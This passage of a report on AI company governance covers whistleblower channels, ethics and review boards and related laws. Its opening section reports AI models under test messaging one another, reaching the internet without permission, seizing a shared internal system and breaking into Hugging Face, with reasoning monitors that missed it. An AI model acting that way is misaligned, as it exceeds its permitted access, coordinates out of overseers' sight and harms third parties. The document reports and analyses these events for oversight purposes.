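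The warning reached executives who could have acted on it. They read it and replied, but their reported answer was about the schedule and did not address whether the monitoring was good enough.

OpenAI's staff then missed several more direct signs. In its technical report on the incident, published in August, OpenAI gives this sequence:

- In late May, an internal team saw models under test leaving messages for one another on a shared internal system and reaching the internet without permission.
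- On June 27, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a test of hacking ability, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On July 5, responders found that models had taken control of the shared system. They took it offline and made repairs, and testing resumed on July 7.
- From July 8, models reached the internet again, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face.
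- On July 19, OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems, and it informed Hugging Face the next day.

OpenAI concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". It says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand in early July how significant the messages between models were. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, wrote more bluntly that the company had missed and failed to act on several warning signs.

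One passage in OpenAI's report supports the two employees. The company had been using software to monitor its models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but had concentrated more on models its staff used for coding than on research and testing. It has since extended this monitoring, and estimates that the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, which could have given the company time to intervene.

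That does not prove that acting on the emails would have prevented the incident. OpenAI made the estimate with hindsight, and nobody has published what monitoring the employees wanted. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a release deadline does not fully explain why the company monitored it so loosely. Executives at a large AI company may also receive many warnings, and people mostly remember the ones that come true. A fair judgment of the decision would require knowing how many similar warnings were groundless.

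OpenAI replied that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems, according to the summary in The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Independent security researchers also told the *Times* that OpenAI at first disregarded the flaws they reported.

Five people familiar with OpenAI told Reuters that employees had warned since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022 that foreign governments and other outsiders could easily obtain the company's secrets, according to the Reuters story in AsiaOne, *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Employees took these warnings, which were about spies rather than models escaping from tests, to top executives and even the board. Some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors.

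OpenAI spokesperson Elana Widmann told Reuters that the company invests heavily in security and that its recent actions showed the programme "identifying risks and responding decisively". OpenAI also said it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, tightly controlled storage. One of Reuters' sources said that the executive Thibault Sottiaux moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work in August 2026, the month after the Hugging Face incident.

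### A missing channel and a channel nobody has to act on

A company lacks a reporting channel when someone who knows of a danger has no safe way to tell anyone who could deal with it. Former OpenAI employees who wanted to warn the public were in that position in 2024. The remedy is to create one, protect the people who use it and stop enforcing agreements that silence them.

None of that would have helped the two employees who emailed the executives, because they needed someone with a duty to act on the warning. A company could create that duty by requiring a written answer within two weeks, sending every unresolved safety concern to the board, or pausing a test until someone outside the product team had reviewed it.

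OpenAI's January 2026 policy creates little duty of this kind. When an employee escalates a safety concern, Compliance and technical experts check whether "the right decision makers" are making, or have made, the decision with enough information. They can then close the matter or pass it to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee "as appropriate". OpenAI stresses that this is not a formal investigation.

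Under that test, a reviewer could have closed the two employees' complaint without asking whether the executives were right. As top executives, they clearly had the authority to decide, so the reviewer would only have had to ask whether they knew enough to do so.

OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports of misconduct, such as fraud or harassment, within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. It sets no such deadlines for safety concerns and promises only to say when the review is over. AIWI also found no way to appeal the outcome.

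There is a reasonable case for treating safety concerns differently from reports of theft. Whether someone stole money is a question of fact, but experts can disagree in good faith about whether a model is safe enough to test. A company would also get little done if any employee's objection could halt its work. OpenAI could still set a deadline for giving a reasoned answer to each safety concern, without giving every employee a veto.

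Since the incident, OpenAI has adopted a stricter rule for some automated alerts. It expects staff on duty to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alarm from its monitoring software is false. It is also writing a procedure for escalating misbehaviour that employees notice and for deciding who may stop a test. That procedure would cover an engineer who saw a model break out, but it might not cover one who warned months before anything went wrong that monitoring was inadequate.

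### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 computing operations, and is stricter for those with large revenues, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026).

The law bans retaliation and requires an anonymous internal channel. The company must give the person who made a report monthly updates while it investigates, share reports and its responses with officers and directors every quarter, and remind staff of their rights every year. AIWI could not find these monthly, quarterly and yearly commitments in OpenAI's policy, though OpenAI may meet them in practice.

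The quarterly report is the most useful of these duties for an overseer, because executives must by law eventually tell the board about a complaint made through the channel. But a quarter is a long time in AI development. Only 46 days passed between the first sign in OpenAI's list, on May 26, and the start of the break-in at Hugging Face. The directors may also read the report and do nothing, since the duty is only to inform them.

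SB 53 protects fewer people and fewer warnings than its purpose suggests. The channel is for "covered employees", whose work involves dealing with critical safety risks. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics of the industry wanted. The law may not protect a salesperson who learns that the company has misled a customer about a dangerous model. OpenAI's policy doesn't limit who may use its anonymous line, which AIWI takes as a sign that the company treats all its employees as covered.

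A safety warning must also concern a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The law lists the ways such harm could arise, and Ganz and Koch would prefer that it not specify them. An employee who had foreseen only the Hugging Face break-in might have struggled to show that it met the threshold.

### Federal whistleblower bills

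No single federal law protects whistleblowers in private companies. Sayidali and colleagues use the Hugging Face incident to show the gap. If an employee had seen the risk beforehand and told a government agency, it is unclear whether the law would have protected her. Most protections for private-sector workers apply only to reports of specific kinds of wrongdoing, and a warning about an unsafe test may involve none of them.

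Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect AI company employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. Federal employees have had protection under the same standard for decades, and courts have not required them to wait for a catastrophe. Under the bill, employees would only need to reasonably believe the danger exists. It covers reports made inside or outside the company, and would stop employers from making staff agree in advance to settle disputes in private arbitration.

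In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The amendment would also cover contractors. A broader bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also has whistleblower provisions.

None of these proposals had become law when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August 2026. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, Lau and colleagues report. Senate negotiators were also drafting a bill that would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Depending on its final wording, such a law could weaken SB 53 before Congress passed anything equivalent.

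Even a strong ban on retaliation helps only employees who can prove it happened. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said her departure was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee. She denies the accusation, and outsiders cannot tell who is right.

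Ganz and Koch would shift more of the burden of proof to the employer. An employee would have to show only that her report contributed to her dismissal. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. They would also treat any punishment within 90 days of a protected report as retaliation unless the company proved otherwise.

Pay and immigration status make AI staff unusually easy to deter from raising concerns. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures showing median pay for engineers at Anthropic of about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in shares or similar rights. Many engineers are foreign nationals who may lose their visas if they lose their jobs, and could then have to fight a legal case from abroad. Ganz and Koch want the law to compensate whistleblowers explicitly for lost shares and to let foreign staff stay in the country temporarily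 if there is reasonable cause to believe their report.

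## Advisory ethics boards

An advisory ethics board is a panel, usually of outside experts, that gives a company nonbinding advice on its products and policies. A board can raise objections that employees have missed or kept to themselves. It also lets a company show the public that someone outside management has reviewed a contentious product.

### Five design choices

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, divide the design of a board into five choices: its responsibilities, legal structure, members, decision-making and resources. They ask how each affects the board's ability to prevent serious harm to large numbers of people. They argue from general principles and a few existing boards, so they cannot measure how much any one choice matters.

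An ethics board may advise the directors on strategy, review planned releases, help assess risks, check the company's risk management, interpret its ethical principles and hear from whistleblowers. Reviewing releases is among the most useful of these tasks because the company can still fix or withhold a model at that stage. Helping with risk assessments can backfire if the company's own testers grow less careful because they expect the ethics board to catch their mistakes. Advising the directors achieves little unless the ethics board can reach them directly and they are willing to act on its advice.

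A board's legal structure can be internal or external. An internal board consists of employees, who know the company and can get information easily. DeepMind's internal review committee, for example, played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins. But management can dissolve an internal board, and members who recommend unwelcome measures may harm their careers. An external board can be a separate legal body whose contract obliges the company to follow its decisions. It is more independent but may wait longer for information, and Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to sign such a contract.

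The choice of the first members can decide whether a board survives. Schuett and colleagues would often have a special formation committee choose them and let the board choose later members. They would let a member be removed only by a special majority and for a serious reason, never for an opinion. Senior members can get executives' attention more easily, though a company may appoint celebrities mainly for publicity. Members also need time. A panel that meets twice a year cannot examine a complicated product closely, but few qualified experts can work on a board full-time.

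Seemingly minor rules on decision-making can weaken a board. If a decision needs too large a majority, the board will tend to do nothing. If only the company can call an extra meeting, the board cannot respond to an emergency. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues knew of only one ethics board, Meta's Oversight Board, whose decisions bound the company. Other boards have to rely on pressure. They can publish their advice, and members can resign in protest, which may encourage employees or shareholders to object too.

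A board needs money, information and outside expertise. A company that funds a board directly can use the money as leverage. Paying several years' funding into a trust in advance reduces that risk. The company can also withhold information, delay it or bury it in long documents, so Schuett and colleagues advise boards to compare what management tells them with what they hear from trusted employees, internal auditors and outside specialists.

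### Google's external council

On March 26, 2019, Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, announced a council of eight outsiders in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*. The council would advise Google on the hardest questions under its AI principles, such as the use of facial recognition. Google planned to hold four meetings that year, starting in April, and to publish a summary of the discussions.

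Two of the appointments drew immediate objections. Fortune (2019) reported that Google employees called for the removal of Kay Coles James, then president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, in an open letter describing her views as "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant". The appointment of Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company, revived concerns about military uses of AI, according to Inquirer Technology's *Google disbands artificial intelligence ethics board* (2019). Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, resigned publicly in protest at how Google had set up the council.

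By April 1 almost a thousand Google employees, academics and others in the industry had signed a protest letter, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google's AI ethics council* (2019). On April 4, nine days after announcing the council, Google added a note to the top of the announcement saying that the council "can't function as we wanted" and that the company was "going back to the drawing board".

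Google's council collapsed because protesters objected to the people the company had chosen, not because of a dispute over a product or the council's advice. A formation committee might have foreseen the objections but could not have solved the problem, because a politically diverse council will include someone many employees dislike.

### DeepMind Health's independent reviewers

DeepMind, a London AI company that Google bought in 2014, gave outside reviewers much stronger rights. When it launched a health division in February 2016, it also announced a panel of nine unpaid reviewers, because it expected the public to worry about a Google company handling hospital data. The panel's chair, Julian Huppert of Jesus College, Cambridge, describes the arrangement in *A New model for oversight of technology companies?*. The reviewers could commission their own investigations at the company's expense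 and look at anything except confidential patient data. They signed no confidentiality agreements and could tell the press whatever they found. Their only real obligation was to publish an annual report, and DeepMind Health had no say in what they wrote.

The reviewers used this freedom. The division's main product was Streams, an app that alerted staff at the Royal Free Hospital in London to patients with signs of acute kidney injury. The panel hired a security firm to examine everything from the app's code to the data centre, then published the firm's full report, which listed several minor flaws. It also commissioned a legal opinion, which cleared DeepMind of taking more control of patient data than the law allowed. In July 2017 the UK's data protection regulator ruled that the hospital had broken the law in how it supplied the data.

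The company responded to much of the panel's advice. By the time the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) published its second report, the division had hired a specialist in handling patient data, acted on the security flaws and put new hospital contracts on its website. Hetan Shah, director of the Royal Statistical Society, had urged other companies with sensitive data to copy the model, according to the Science Media Centre. The panel knew of only one similar arrangement, at the company Yoti.

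In that second report, the reviewers asked whether Alphabet, the parent company of Google and DeepMind, could order the health division to break its promises. They recommended finding ways to keep voluntary commitments in force despite a change of leadership or a decision by the owners. Replying for the division in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, Dominic King promised more clarity about its legally binding contracts with hospitals but offered no plan for protecting the voluntary commitments.

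Later in 2018 an internal reorganisation closed the division. Its research returned to the rest of DeepMind and its products went to Google Health. Neither organisation kept an equivalent panel, so the reviewers lost their role even though no one had dismissed them or rejected a report.

The reviewers had not been fully independent even before that. Under rules agreed in 2018, DeepMind's head of applied AI had the final say on new reviewers. The panel also had no confidentiality agreements, so nobody could tell it about matters at Alphabet that required one. This made it hard for the panel to foresee a reorganisation imposed from above.

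Huppert, who is judging his own work, calls the result "a mixed bag". He believes the panel improved the division but did not convince the public to trust it. Journalists were so used to sanitised reports that they sometimes took the panel's minor criticisms as hints of something worse.

### DeepMind's attempt to gain legal independence

DeepMind's managers also negotiated with their parent company for years to get an independent legal structure, arguing that their research was too sensitive for ordinary corporate control. Their proposals included a partial spin-off and a legal form that non-profit groups use, according to Singh's *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (2021).

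In late April 2021 DeepMind told its staff that Google had called off talks about giving DeepMind more autonomy, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives was to review DeepMind's work. Such a board could question a project, but most of its members would work for the company that stood to profit from it.

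DeepMind's managers had little bargaining power because Google already owned the company. They could offer only their willingness to stay. Google also had reason to refuse a separation, which could have left it paying for research it did not control.

Google has since integrated DeepMind more closely. In April 2023 it merged DeepMind with Brain, its other AI research group, to speed up progress (Alba and Love, 2023, *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*). In August 2026 an engineer told Fortune (2026) that the company had slowly been moving reporting lines away from Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder. A Google spokesperson disputed that power was shifting to the head office in California, and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy under the executive Koray Kavukcuoglu. Google can withdraw this kind of autonomy, which is why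 the managers had wanted a legal structure.

### Axon's ethics board and the Taser drone

Axon makes Taser stun guns and is the main US supplier of police body cameras. Its ethics board had twelve members in 2022, including academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials. The company paid each member $5,000 a year, plus $5,000 for each meeting attended. The board held only two official meetings a year, with informal contact in between. It published reports, and its operating principles required Axon to consult it before announcing a plan like the armed drone.

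For several years Axon often took the board's advice. In 2019 the board concluded that facial recognition was too unreliable for body cameras, and Axon agreed not to use it. The company also withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media. Members describe these successes in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) and acknowledge that Axon rejected their advice on other occasions.

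Axon's ethics board spent more than a year considering a drone armed with a Taser. Axon proposed a small trial in which police would use the drone only where it might keep an officer from having to fire a gun. In spring 2022 the board voted 8–4 against the trial. The board knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so it also set out the controls a responsible trial would need.

On June 2, 2022, less than ten days after a mass shooting at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a plan to place Taser drones in schools and other public places, where cameras and AI would constantly monitor for an attack. Axon's ethics board had never considered drones as an answer to mass shootings. Its former chair, the law professor Barry Friedman, said in The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) that he had "begged" Smith not to announce the plan without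 consulting the board.

Smith argued that the drone could save lives and that the public should discuss the idea, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). Nine of the board's twelve members resigned on June 6. They wrote that they had always understood their role to be advisory but had "lost faith in Axon's ability to be a responsible partner".

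### What the Axon resignations achieved

Axon paused the drone project as the nine members left. Smith's announcement had already caused widespread alarm, so the resignations may not have been the only reason for the pause. The Jubitz Family Foundation also proposed that shareholders vote to end the project, complaining that Axon had not sought meaningful advice from its ethics board.

Axon remained interested in armed drones after the pause. In April 2023 the company wrote that it still saw long-term opportunities for robots with less-lethal weapons, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian drone maker. A spokesperson told The Markup that the Taser drone was still at an early stage, with nothing for sale, and that Axon was looking for situations where it would most reduce harm.

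By resigning, the members gave up their access to Axon's unannounced plans. In September 2022 the company created an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council. An Axon executive vice president leads the council, which advises on "a limited number of products per year". The Markup found no public reports from the new council, and the old board's reports had disappeared from Axon's website. Members can threaten to resign repeatedly, but they lose that leverage once they leave, and the company then chooses their successors.

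The board's best-known success was also temporary. Its advice kept facial recognition off Axon's cameras for six years, but in December 2025 about 50 police officers in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with facial recognition. The software compared faces with watch lists of about 7,000 people, and staff checked the results later at the station. In Ada Derana's *AI-powered police body cameras get tested in Canada* (2025), Smith describes the trial as early research and argues that the technology has become much more accurate. Friedman replies that Axon should publish the evaluations behind that claim.

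### OpenAI's council on well-being

OpenAI announced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on October 14, 2025. The council advises on how ChatGPT affects users' emotions and mental health, especially teenagers'. It began with eight researchers and other experts, but by June 2026 the company's announcement named only six and did not explain the change. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) states the limits of the council's role: "We remain responsible for the decisions we make". Before the council formally existed, some members helped OpenAI decide which parental controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress.

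The Decoder, relaying a *Wall Street Journal* report, says that chief executive Sam Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica within hours of OpenAI introducing the council, and that he did so without warning employees. The council unanimously advised against the feature, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, which draws on the same reporting. Members feared that users would become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would get access. One member, citing users who had killed themselves after becoming attached to the chatbot, warned of a "sexy suicide coach". At one point OpenAI's age checks misclassified about 12% of underage users as adults.

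OpenAI kept working on the feature, although it planned to allow only text at launch. In early March 2026 it postponed the launch indefinitely. The company said it wanted to focus on other products and also cited internal concerns and technical problems, but it still intended to release the feature. The council's warning may have contributed to the delay, though OpenAI did not mention it in its reported explanation. OpenAI had not promised the council a right to publish its advice, and the public learned of the warning from the press.

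### The charge of ethics washing

Critics accuse a company of "ethics washing" when it uses ethical principles or an ethics board mainly for publicity and doesn't change its behavior. OpenAI could face this accusation over its council, because it presented the council as a source of guidance on well-being and then continued with a feature that every member opposed. But a company that rejects one piece of advice may still take the rest seriously. Huppert, who thinks many similar bodies are ethics washing, argues that his panel was different because it could investigate and publish freely.

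Defenders of advisory boards can point to products that changed. Some changes required little sacrifice, such as the gentler wording of OpenAI's messages to parents. Axon gave up more in 2019 when it held off on facial recognition, which police agencies wanted. But Smith cited "technological limitations" as well as ethical concerns at the time, according to Malwarebytes' *Canadian police trialing facial recognition bodycams* (2025), so Axon might have waited even without the board's advice.

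Axon also gained good publicity from the decision. In *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras* (2025), a post announcing that Axon was resuming the work, Smith recalls that the company was the first in its industry to say "not yet". The decision both restrained Axon and improved its reputation, so publicity alone does not prove ethics washing. A better test is whether a company still listens when advised to give up a product its chief executive wants, and Axon failed that test in 2022.

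Members of an advisory board can punish a company that ignores them by resigning publicly. At Axon this worked because the members were free to explain themselves. In their letter they revealed the 8–4 vote and the broken promise to consult them, neither of which the company had planned to publicize. Members bound by strict confidentiality might not be able to say why they left. Resignation hurts a company only if customers, employees or investors care about the reason.

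Ryan Calo, a law professor and one of the nine members who resigned from Axon's board, concluded that "law needs to be a backstop" because ethical advice is not binding. Huppert also wants stronger legislation, but he thinks it can set only a minimum and that outside reviewers can push companies to do better. For the Edmonton trial, the police were legally required to send Alberta's privacy commissioner an assessment of the risks. They submitted it on December 2, the day they announced the trial, and officers were already using the cameras while the commissioner's office reviewed it.

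## Review boards that can approve or block

A review board has binding power: either work cannot start until the board approves it, or the company must follow the board's rulings. Axon's ethics board, by contrast, voted against a trial of armed drones, but the company remained free to run one. The oldest model of a review board still in wide use comes from medicine. A US hospital or university that wants federal money for an experiment on people must normally submit its plan to an institutional review board (IRB).

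### How an institutional review board works

Congress required these boards in 1974, two years after a news report exposed the Tuskegee syphilis study. Since 1932 the US Public Health Service had been observing hundreds of Black men, some of them with syphilis, to record how the disease develops. Penicillin had become the standard treatment by 1943, but the service did not offer it to the men until the story broke, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO) report *Institutional Review Boards* (2023). GAO investigates federal programmes for Congress.

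The federal rules for IRBs, known as the Common Rule, cover research that federal agencies conduct or fund. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) publishes them. HHS's *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) sets these conditions for membership:

- The board has at least five members with varied backgrounds.
- At least one member works mainly in science and at least one outside it.
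- At least one member has no other connection with the institution and no close relative there.
- A member with a conflicting interest in a study may answer questions about it but may not help review it.

A majority of the members, including a nonscientist, must attend a meeting, and a study needs the votes of a majority of those present. A five-member board can therefore approve a study with two votes at a meeting of three, and neither vote has to come from the outsider.

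The board can approve a study, require changes before approval, or reject it. For a trial of a new sedative, for example, it might require a lower starting dose and a clearer consent form. Before approving a study, the board must determine that the plan keeps risks as low as possible, that the likely benefits justify those risks, and that participants will understand what they are agreeing to. If it rejects the study, it must give written reasons and let the researcher reply. A single experienced member can approve some low-risk studies, but only the full board can reject one.

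University officials can stop a study that the board has approved, but they cannot authorise one that it has not. Because a study cannot start without the board's approval, a dean who wants the grant money cannot overrule a refusal or wait for the board to lose interest.

The board keeps its power after the study begins. It reviews riskier research at least once a year and can send someone to watch. It can suspend a study that breaks the board's conditions or causes unexpected serious harm, and must then tell the institution and the head of the federal department. Researchers need the board's approval before they change their plan, unless the change is needed to remove an immediate hazard.

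An IRB can block research, but the Common Rule does not give its members fixed terms or stop the institution from replacing them. The rule also does not require the board to publish its decisions, although federal officials can inspect its records.

The Common Rule tells IRBs not to consider the long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces. If an AI company's review board followed the same rule, it could approve a test of an AI model because the test was safe for the volunteers, and ignore what criminals might later do with the model.

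### A fictitious device and three real boards

An IRB can have all these powers and still fail to protect people. In 2002 a 47-year-old man died in Texas during a trial of an antipsychotic drug, after 22 days of symptoms that included fever and kidney failure. The drug's warning label listed some of the serious side effects, but the IRB had not made sure participants were told about them. The lead researcher had also repeatedly handed control of the trial to a man with no US medical licence. Kutz (2009) described the case to Congress in *Human Subjects Research*, along with the results of an undercover test by GAO.

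GAO's investigators invented a company, a researcher and a device to help women heal after surgery. The device matched several official examples of products that pose a significant risk. The investigators left parts of their study plan vague, forged a CV and a medical licence, and sent the plan to three independent IRBs, private boards that are not part of the organization doing the research.

One board approved the study unanimously after minor edits. The investigators had told the board that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared the device. A search of the FDA's online database would have shown no such clearance, but the board did not check. It asked for a consent form that a fifth-grader could read. Its minutes called the device "probably very safe", though it never saw the animal studies that the plan mentioned.

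Another board asked for the results of those animal studies, and one of its employees later called the plan "junk". The third wanted to see the diagram on which the researcher would record incisions, and a member described the study as the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". The investigators lacked the expertise to answer the two boards' questions and withdrew both applications. None of the three boards questioned the forged CV or licence.

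GAO had picked boards that asked for relatively little initial paperwork, so one approval out of three does not give a failure rate for IRBs in general. But the test shows that the same plan could pass or fail depending on which board a company chose. The two stricter boards stopped the study without noticing the forgeries, by asking for evidence that a real company would have had.

Before approaching the real boards, GAO had invented an IRB and registered it with HHS. The fake board had a website, a mailbox and advertisements promising "Fast Approval!" A real company asked it to approve a new clinic for trials involving invasive surgery, and five other companies enquired. The three HHS employees who handled about 600 registrations and related applications a month did not check whether the contents were true.

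The real board that had approved the device agreed to stop reviewing new studies of FDA-regulated products and later closed. HHS added notices to its website explaining that a board's registration does not mean HHS has judged it competent.

### Boards paid by those they review

Independent IRBs are mostly businesses that charge for reviewing other organizations' research. In 2012 they reviewed 25% of the US research on experimental drugs that GAO analysed, and by 2021 they reviewed 48%. The number of independent boards fell over the same period as they merged, partly because private equity firms invested in them.

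A commercial board that often refuses approval may lose customers to a more lenient one. The factory auditors in Gujarat had a similar incentive when factories chose and paid them. GAO reports that some policymakers fear independent boards will put the number of studies they review, and so their revenue, ahead of protecting participants. University boards also have a reason to be lenient, because research grants help support the university. GAO's undercover test included no university boards, and two of the three commercial boards rejected the fake study.

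Senator Elizabeth Warren was one of the senators who asked for GAO's 2023 report, and her office said that the private equity takeover of IRBs had worsened conflicts of interest and gaps in oversight (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2023). That may be true, but nobody has measured whether these boards protect people less well. GAO found that neither the FDA nor the HHS office responsible for IRBs had assessed how effective any IRBs are. Effectiveness is hard to assess, partly because researchers have no validated measure of it. The absence of harm doesn't show that a board reviewed studies carefully, because a careless board may approve many studies that happen to hurt nobody.

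The agencies inspect IRBs for compliance, but not often. The United States had about 2,300 boards. The FDA averaged 133 inspections a year between 2010 and 2021, and the HHS office aimed for three or four routine ones a year. GAO recommended that both agencies assess the risks annually to determine whether they were inspecting enough boards.

The choice of board matters more now than it did at the time of the undercover test. Since 2020, HHS-supported studies run at several US institutions have generally had to use a single IRB, which the lead institution may propose. This saves ten hospitals from each reviewing the same plan, but a lax board can then approve a study for all ten, with no second board to ask for the animal results.

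### The Deployment Safety Board and the test in India

The Common Rule does not usually apply when a technology company tests a product on its users at its own expense. In 2021, when no law required it, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was meant to review powerful new models before release. Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI and used its models in products such as the Bing search engine.

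Microsoft (2023) described the process to the British government. Microsoft and OpenAI agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review, either before a model's first release or before someone built it into another product. Staff then wrote up how they had identified, measured and reduced the risks, including through tests in which people deliberately tried to make the model misbehave. The board also reviewed the model's capabilities. Microsoft then did a separate safety review of the product that would contain the model. It named GPT-4, released in March 2023, as one of the models the joint board had reviewed.

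But Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 on the public in 2022 without the board's clearance. According to an April 2026 *New Yorker* investigation, summarized in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, Microsoft put the model into Bing in India without telling users, although OpenAI had advised against the test. Microsoft first denied the account, then confirmed it.

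Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, spoke about the Indian test in 2024. In a *New York Times* article republished by the NZ Herald, he said safety procedures such as the joint board rarely seemed to slow anything down.

It is hard to establish which model Indian users encountered and when. In February 2023, a version of Bing that called itself Sydney told a *New York Times* columnist that it loved him and wanted to escape the search engine. Fortune (2023) then reported that people in India appeared to have come across the chatbot months earlier. Microsoft told Semafor that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, using "earlier models". That may accurately describe the first tests, but it does not show which model Microsoft was using two years later.

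Microsoft's statement that the board reviewed GPT-4 can also be true, since the board could have reviewed it after the Indian test and before the official release. An IRB, by contrast, has to approve a study before the first participant takes part. If a company doesn't have to count a small, unannounced trial as a release, some members of the public will use the product before the board has considered it.

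The Deployment Safety Board also had no outside authority to enforce its decisions, whereas a university that ignores its IRB risks losing federal research money. If Microsoft ignored the joint board, OpenAI could complain or stop supplying models, which would have hurt OpenAI's own business. Both companies stood to gain from an early launch, so neither was well placed to restrain the other.

### Meta's Oversight Board

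Meta's Oversight Board is more independent of the company it oversees. Meta, then called Facebook, launched it in 2019 after several crises over what it allowed on its platforms. The company funds the board through a trust, committing $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. Meta cannot take the money back if it dislikes a ruling, but it can decide not to add more when the money runs low, so the trust protects the board for only some years at a time.

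A user whose post Meta removed can appeal to the board after using up Meta's own appeals. Users can also appeal when Meta leaves up a post they reported, and Meta can refer cases itself. The board chooses which cases to hear, and Meta must then restore or remove the post as the board decides, unless that would break the law. Meta may also ask for an advisory opinion on a general policy. It must respond publicly but does not have to follow the opinion.

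In the board's best-known case, its binding ruling corrected Facebook's decision but left the company to choose the new penalty. Facebook suspended Donald Trump's account indefinitely after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021 and referred the decision to the board. In May the board upheld the suspension but ruled that it could not be open-ended, and gave Facebook six months to choose a proportionate penalty. Facebook chose a two-year suspension.

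The same case exposed a weakness in the board's access to information. The board asked Facebook 46 questions, and the company refused outright to answer seven, including some about whether the platform's design had made Trump's posts more visible. Without those answers, the board could judge the posts but not Facebook's own part in spreading them.

Kenji Yoshino and Ronaldo Lemos, both members of the Oversight Board, report in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (2026) that the board had issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations by July 2026. They report that Meta had adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part.

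That is a high rate for advice that Meta is free to reject, but the board calculated it. The figure also combines full and partial adoption, and a request for clearer wording counts as much as a request to change how Meta treats politicians. It leaves out decisions on which Meta never sought the board's advice.

### The policy changes of January 2025

Meta made a decision of that kind on January 7, 2025. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosen its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender. Meta would replace professional fact-checkers with Community Notes, a system in which users write and rate corrections to posts. These changes affected far more posts than all the board's rulings combined. Meta did not ask the board for an advisory opinion first, and the board had no power to require it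 to do so.

Zuckerberg argued that the old system made too many mistakes and removed too much legitimate speech. Many people who disliked the new rules would still accept that a company should set its own policies, and the board's founding documents never gave it a vote on them. Meta therefore broke no rule when it bypassed the board and overrode it by rewriting the policies that the board applies.

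The board could still judge individual posts under the new rules, but it could not restore the old ones. In April 2025 it criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily and outside its regular procedure, and asked the company to assess their effect on human rights. It could do so because it measures Meta's conduct against international human rights law as well as the company's own rules. In March 2026, as Meta prepared to extend Community Notes beyond the United States, the board warned of risks to human rights, Tech Policy Press reported.

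The board was still operating in 2026. Meta still had to follow its rulings on posts, but could still choose whether to follow its advice on policy.

### The proposal to copy the Oversight Board

Yoshino and Lemos want AI companies to create similar bodies. They agree that AI needs legislation but expect companies to move on to new technology before lawmakers have dealt with the old. An oversight body could respond faster. As members of the Oversight Board, they have an interest in its reputation, though they also call it a work in progress and "far from perfect".

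Their design would protect an AI oversight body from pressure by giving it funding the company could not withdraw and members from many parts of the world, who would serve fixed, staggered terms and could be removed only for cause. The body would publish reasoned decisions, some binding and some advisory, and the company would have to respond publicly to both kinds. The body would apply standards that the company could not change for convenience, such as human rights law or commitments made in advance.

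The last of these conditions addresses what happened at Meta in 2025. An AI company that had promised not to release a model without certain safeguards could not drop the promise shortly before a launch and then ask the body to apply the weaker rules. A company that agreed to this would give up considerable flexibility, because safety commitments written for one generation of models can become outdated within a year, and it would need someone else's permission to correct them.

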